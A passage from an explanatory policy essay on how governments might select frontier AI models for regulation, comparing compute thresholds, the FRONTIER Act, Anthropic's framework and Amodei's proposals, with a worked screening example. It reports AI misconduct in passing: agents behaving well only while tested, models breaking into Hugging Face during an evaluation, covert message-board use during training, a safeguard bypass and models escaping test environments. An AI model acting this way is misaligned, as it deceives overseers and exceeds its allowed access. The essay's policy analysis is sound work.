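They also argued that testing such an agent can't establish that it is safe. An agent that recognizes the test may behave well until it is free to act, and a test realistic enough to fool it may itself be dangerous. They therefore proposed that governments prevent developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and control the resources needed to build them.

An advantage of this rule is that the regulator could apply it before training, when the developer already knows what goal it plans to reward. But the regulator would still need to estimate which planners could become dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues would base that estimate partly on the resources used to train them. So their proposal considers a model's design as well as its scale.

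It is also hard to say which current models a ban on training for long-term goals would cover. Pre-training doesn't involve pursuing a distant goal, and the reinforcement learning that follows uses tasks that may last minutes or hours. A rule that counted only goals lasting years might cover none of these models, while one that counted hour-long tasks could cover most of the leading ones, including many that nobody has reason to ban.

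### Rules for large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of individual models, which would avoid some of these arguments about design. A company's accounts are available before it trains its next model. Company-wide rules can also cover things that no single model's score measures, such as how well the company protects parameters from theft and how it uses models internally.

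The main American proposals combine company size with compute. Anthropic's June 2026 framework and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, set different limits. The table uses the act's definitions as summarized by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, large developer | FRONTIER Act, very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
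| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | Over $500 million a year from AI | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | At least $1 billion on AI development | At least $10 billion on AI development |
| Must the company meet both money limits? | No, either is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Period | One year | 36 months | 36 months |

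The word "or" in Anthropic's proposal matters for companies that spend heavily but have little revenue. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year trying to build the most capable model in the world and sells nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully once it trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the FRONTIER Act, it wouldn't count as a large developer until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent. It would still be a "frontier developer", the act's lowest tier, if its model was above 10²⁶ FLOP.

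In other cases, the act covers companies that Anthropic's framework doesn't. A company that spends $400 million a year on AI and earns $100 million would be too small for the framework, but after three years its spending would make it a large developer under the act. The act also combines the finances of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid coverage by splitting into several small firms. Money spent on security and evaluation counts too, according to the bill text also published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company could therefore reach a higher tier partly by spending more on safety, though training costs will usually matter much more.

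Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report safety incidents. The largest would also have to hire outside verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that the department could adjust the thresholds by issuing a rule, which would be faster than passing a new law.

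All these company limits miss a startup or university with a small, dangerous model. A compute threshold tends to miss them too, because money and compute usually go together. Requiring both therefore mainly reduces the number of harmless models covered, which protects small firms from needless costs but doesn't catch the dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. Sacks objects that even Anthropic's limits would eventually cover too many companies, while the blogger thezvi, in *AI #173*, described the framework's duties for developers as "not ambitious".

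### What can a government do with a model it has selected?

Even a good selection rule achieves little if the government can't act on the test results. Anthropic's June framework suggested several powers, including fines and bans on further releases when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. The draft bill Anthropic later showed Congress had a higher bar for blocking a model, requiring an imminent risk of very large harm. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

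Under the draft, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend it.

Without such limits, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, CNA reports. According to thezvi, it did so because the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 could be bypassed by asking the model to fix weaknesses in code. Older models from Anthropic and OpenAI could easily find the same weaknesses. If that account is right, the government singled out a model for an ability that competitors' models shared. A written standard and a judge would make such a decision harder to repeat.

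But the same protections could slow the response to a real danger. A model might be very likely to help someone build a weapon within two years, yet pose no "imminent" risk today. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi considered Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. thezvi also considered it not clearly better than passing nothing, since it would override so much state law. Charlie Bullock, who thinks the act is stronger, still called the draft "pretty reasonable".

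The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would also replace state laws on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the federal rules selected the wrong models, those states would have less room to correct the mistake.

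### When should scrutiny start?

Companies often use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, a model can write code for the company's own systems, help train its successor or escape from a badly built test environment.

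Several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* notes that models had used a shared message board during training for months before the company detected it. A rule that applied only from a model's release would have required nothing before either event.

Whether the AI Act covers a model depends partly on whether a company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their market release. A developer that plans to sell a model above the compute threshold must still notify the Commission early, but the gap in coverage is wider for a model the company never intends to sell, such as one it keeps for its own AI research.

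Some American rules and proposals cover more of what a company does internally. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company that has "initiated training" of a frontier model, even if it hasn't finished. Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that was substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. But if a model can go from training to internal use in a few weeks, it could be in use for months before a report covers it.

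On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed starting earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and controls on the pace of frontier development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, and "full" means without any human involvement. Amodei rejected stopping development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

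Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train it or use it internally. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block training or internal use as well as release.

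An assessment at the start of training can't test the finished model. The company can forecast the model's abilities, but forecasts of particular skills are unreliable. It does know how it will guard the parameters, which computers the model will be able to reach and who will watch the training. A regulator could check those facts first, then test saved versions of the model as training continues.

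Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun waiting voluntarily, but for only 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay would give people time to study the model before it helped develop another, which might inherit any hidden fault.

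For the last principle, Amodei preferred capability thresholds to limits on compute. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his proposal to block training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He gave no values for the thresholds and wants a qualified agency to set them, so it is not yet possible to tell which models the rule would stop.

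Critics disagree about whether these proposals are too weak or too burdensome. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported independent audits but doubted that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't satisfy on paper. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's use of one framework to comply with SB 53 and another as its own policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic he quoted, said the SB 53 version had no binding provisions on internal use.

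Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would still need a way to identify these systems before anyone built them.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that Amodei had said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that established companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules and keeping out competitors.

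Anthropic's June framework offers some answers to the worry about officials, such as court review and a requirement to treat equally capable models the same way. The worry about competitors is similar to Sacks's. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm would face them just as it began to catch up.

### Three models, two stages

A regulator can combine many of these rules by using cheap checks to select models and running expensive tests only on those. Three invented models show how this might work.

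Atlas is a general model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Its developer earns $8 billion a year from AI and spends $6 billion a year developing it.

Ferret is a small reasoning model with 20 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens using 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The startup that built it earns $30 million a year and has 2,000 business customers. It sells Ferret with a strong scaffold that lets the model run commands on a computer for 12 hours without approval.

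Helix is a specialized DNA model from a university laboratory. It has 5 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion bases, including the genomes of viruses that infect people. Its training took 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the 10²³ threshold for biological models in the revoked executive order.

| First-stage rule | Atlas | Ferret | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Caught before training | Missed | Missed |
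| Anthropic's company rule | Caught before training | Missed | Missed |
| FRONTIER Act | Caught when training starts | Missed | Missed |
| 10,000 European business users | Caught after release, if popular | Missed | Missed |
| Designation by the Commission | Unnecessary | Possible once someone notices it | Probably impossible |
| Short test of general ability | Caught once trained | Caught once trained, if it scores well | Missed |
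| Long periods without approval | Caught when connected to tools | Caught when connected to the scaffold | Missed |
| Question about dangerous training data | Missed, unless it used such data | Missed, unless it used such data | Caught before training |

Cohen and colleagues' rule could cover Atlas or Ferret before training if the model's developer planned to reward success over a long enough period. It would not cover Helix, which only predicts sequences.

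Suppose the regulator uses three checks in the first stage: training compute, a short automated test, and a form covering sensitive data and plans for autonomous use. Any one of them can send a model to the second stage, where specialists test it thoroughly.

Atlas reaches the second stage while it is still being planned. The regulator checks the developer's security, and testers examine saved versions of the model during training. If a saved version can break into a hardened system, the developer has to improve its safeguards before using the model more widely inside the company. Testers repeat their tests on the finished model before release.

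Ferret passes the compute check, but the startup has stated on the form that the model will run unattended, so the regulator gives it a short cyber test with tools. Suppose Ferret completes 20% of the tasks in a plain chat window and 45% with a standard scaffold, and the threshold for further testing is 40%. Only the version with the scaffold goes on to the second stage, where testers use the startup's own software and a much larger token budget. If the scaffold had come from another company six months after Ferret's release, the short test would have missed the danger. The regulator would need to repeat the test when much better scaffolds appeared.

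The form identifies the virus genomes in Helix's planned training data before training begins. A test written for chatbots would be useless for Helix, so the second stage requires biologists. They might try to design a harmless virus that infects bacteria, with some using Helix and others using older tools. If Helix gives them no extra help, the concern was a false alarm and the laboratory can release the model. If it helps a great deal, the laboratory could remove the most dangerous data or restrict access.

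This check relies on the laboratory knowing that the form exists and answering honestly. A university research group may have nobody whose job is to follow AI law. Its funders or the suppliers of sequence data could ask the same question.

Using more checks catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute check alone might flag 6 of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones (about 20), so about 26 models would need full tests. All three checks together might flag 9 dangerous models and 8% of the harmless ones (about 79), so about 88 would need full tests. If full testing correctly identified 95% of the dangerous models tested, the regulator would find an average of 8.6 of the 10 using all three checks, compared with 5.7 using compute alone.

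If each full test cost $500,000, the extra 62 tests would cost $31 million and find about three more dangerous models, at roughly $11 million each. That would be worth paying even if finding each model cut the chance of $10 billion in damage by only 0.2 percentage points, an expected saving of $20 million. Finding enough staff may be harder than finding the money, because 88 full tests a year is more than four times the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted to select.
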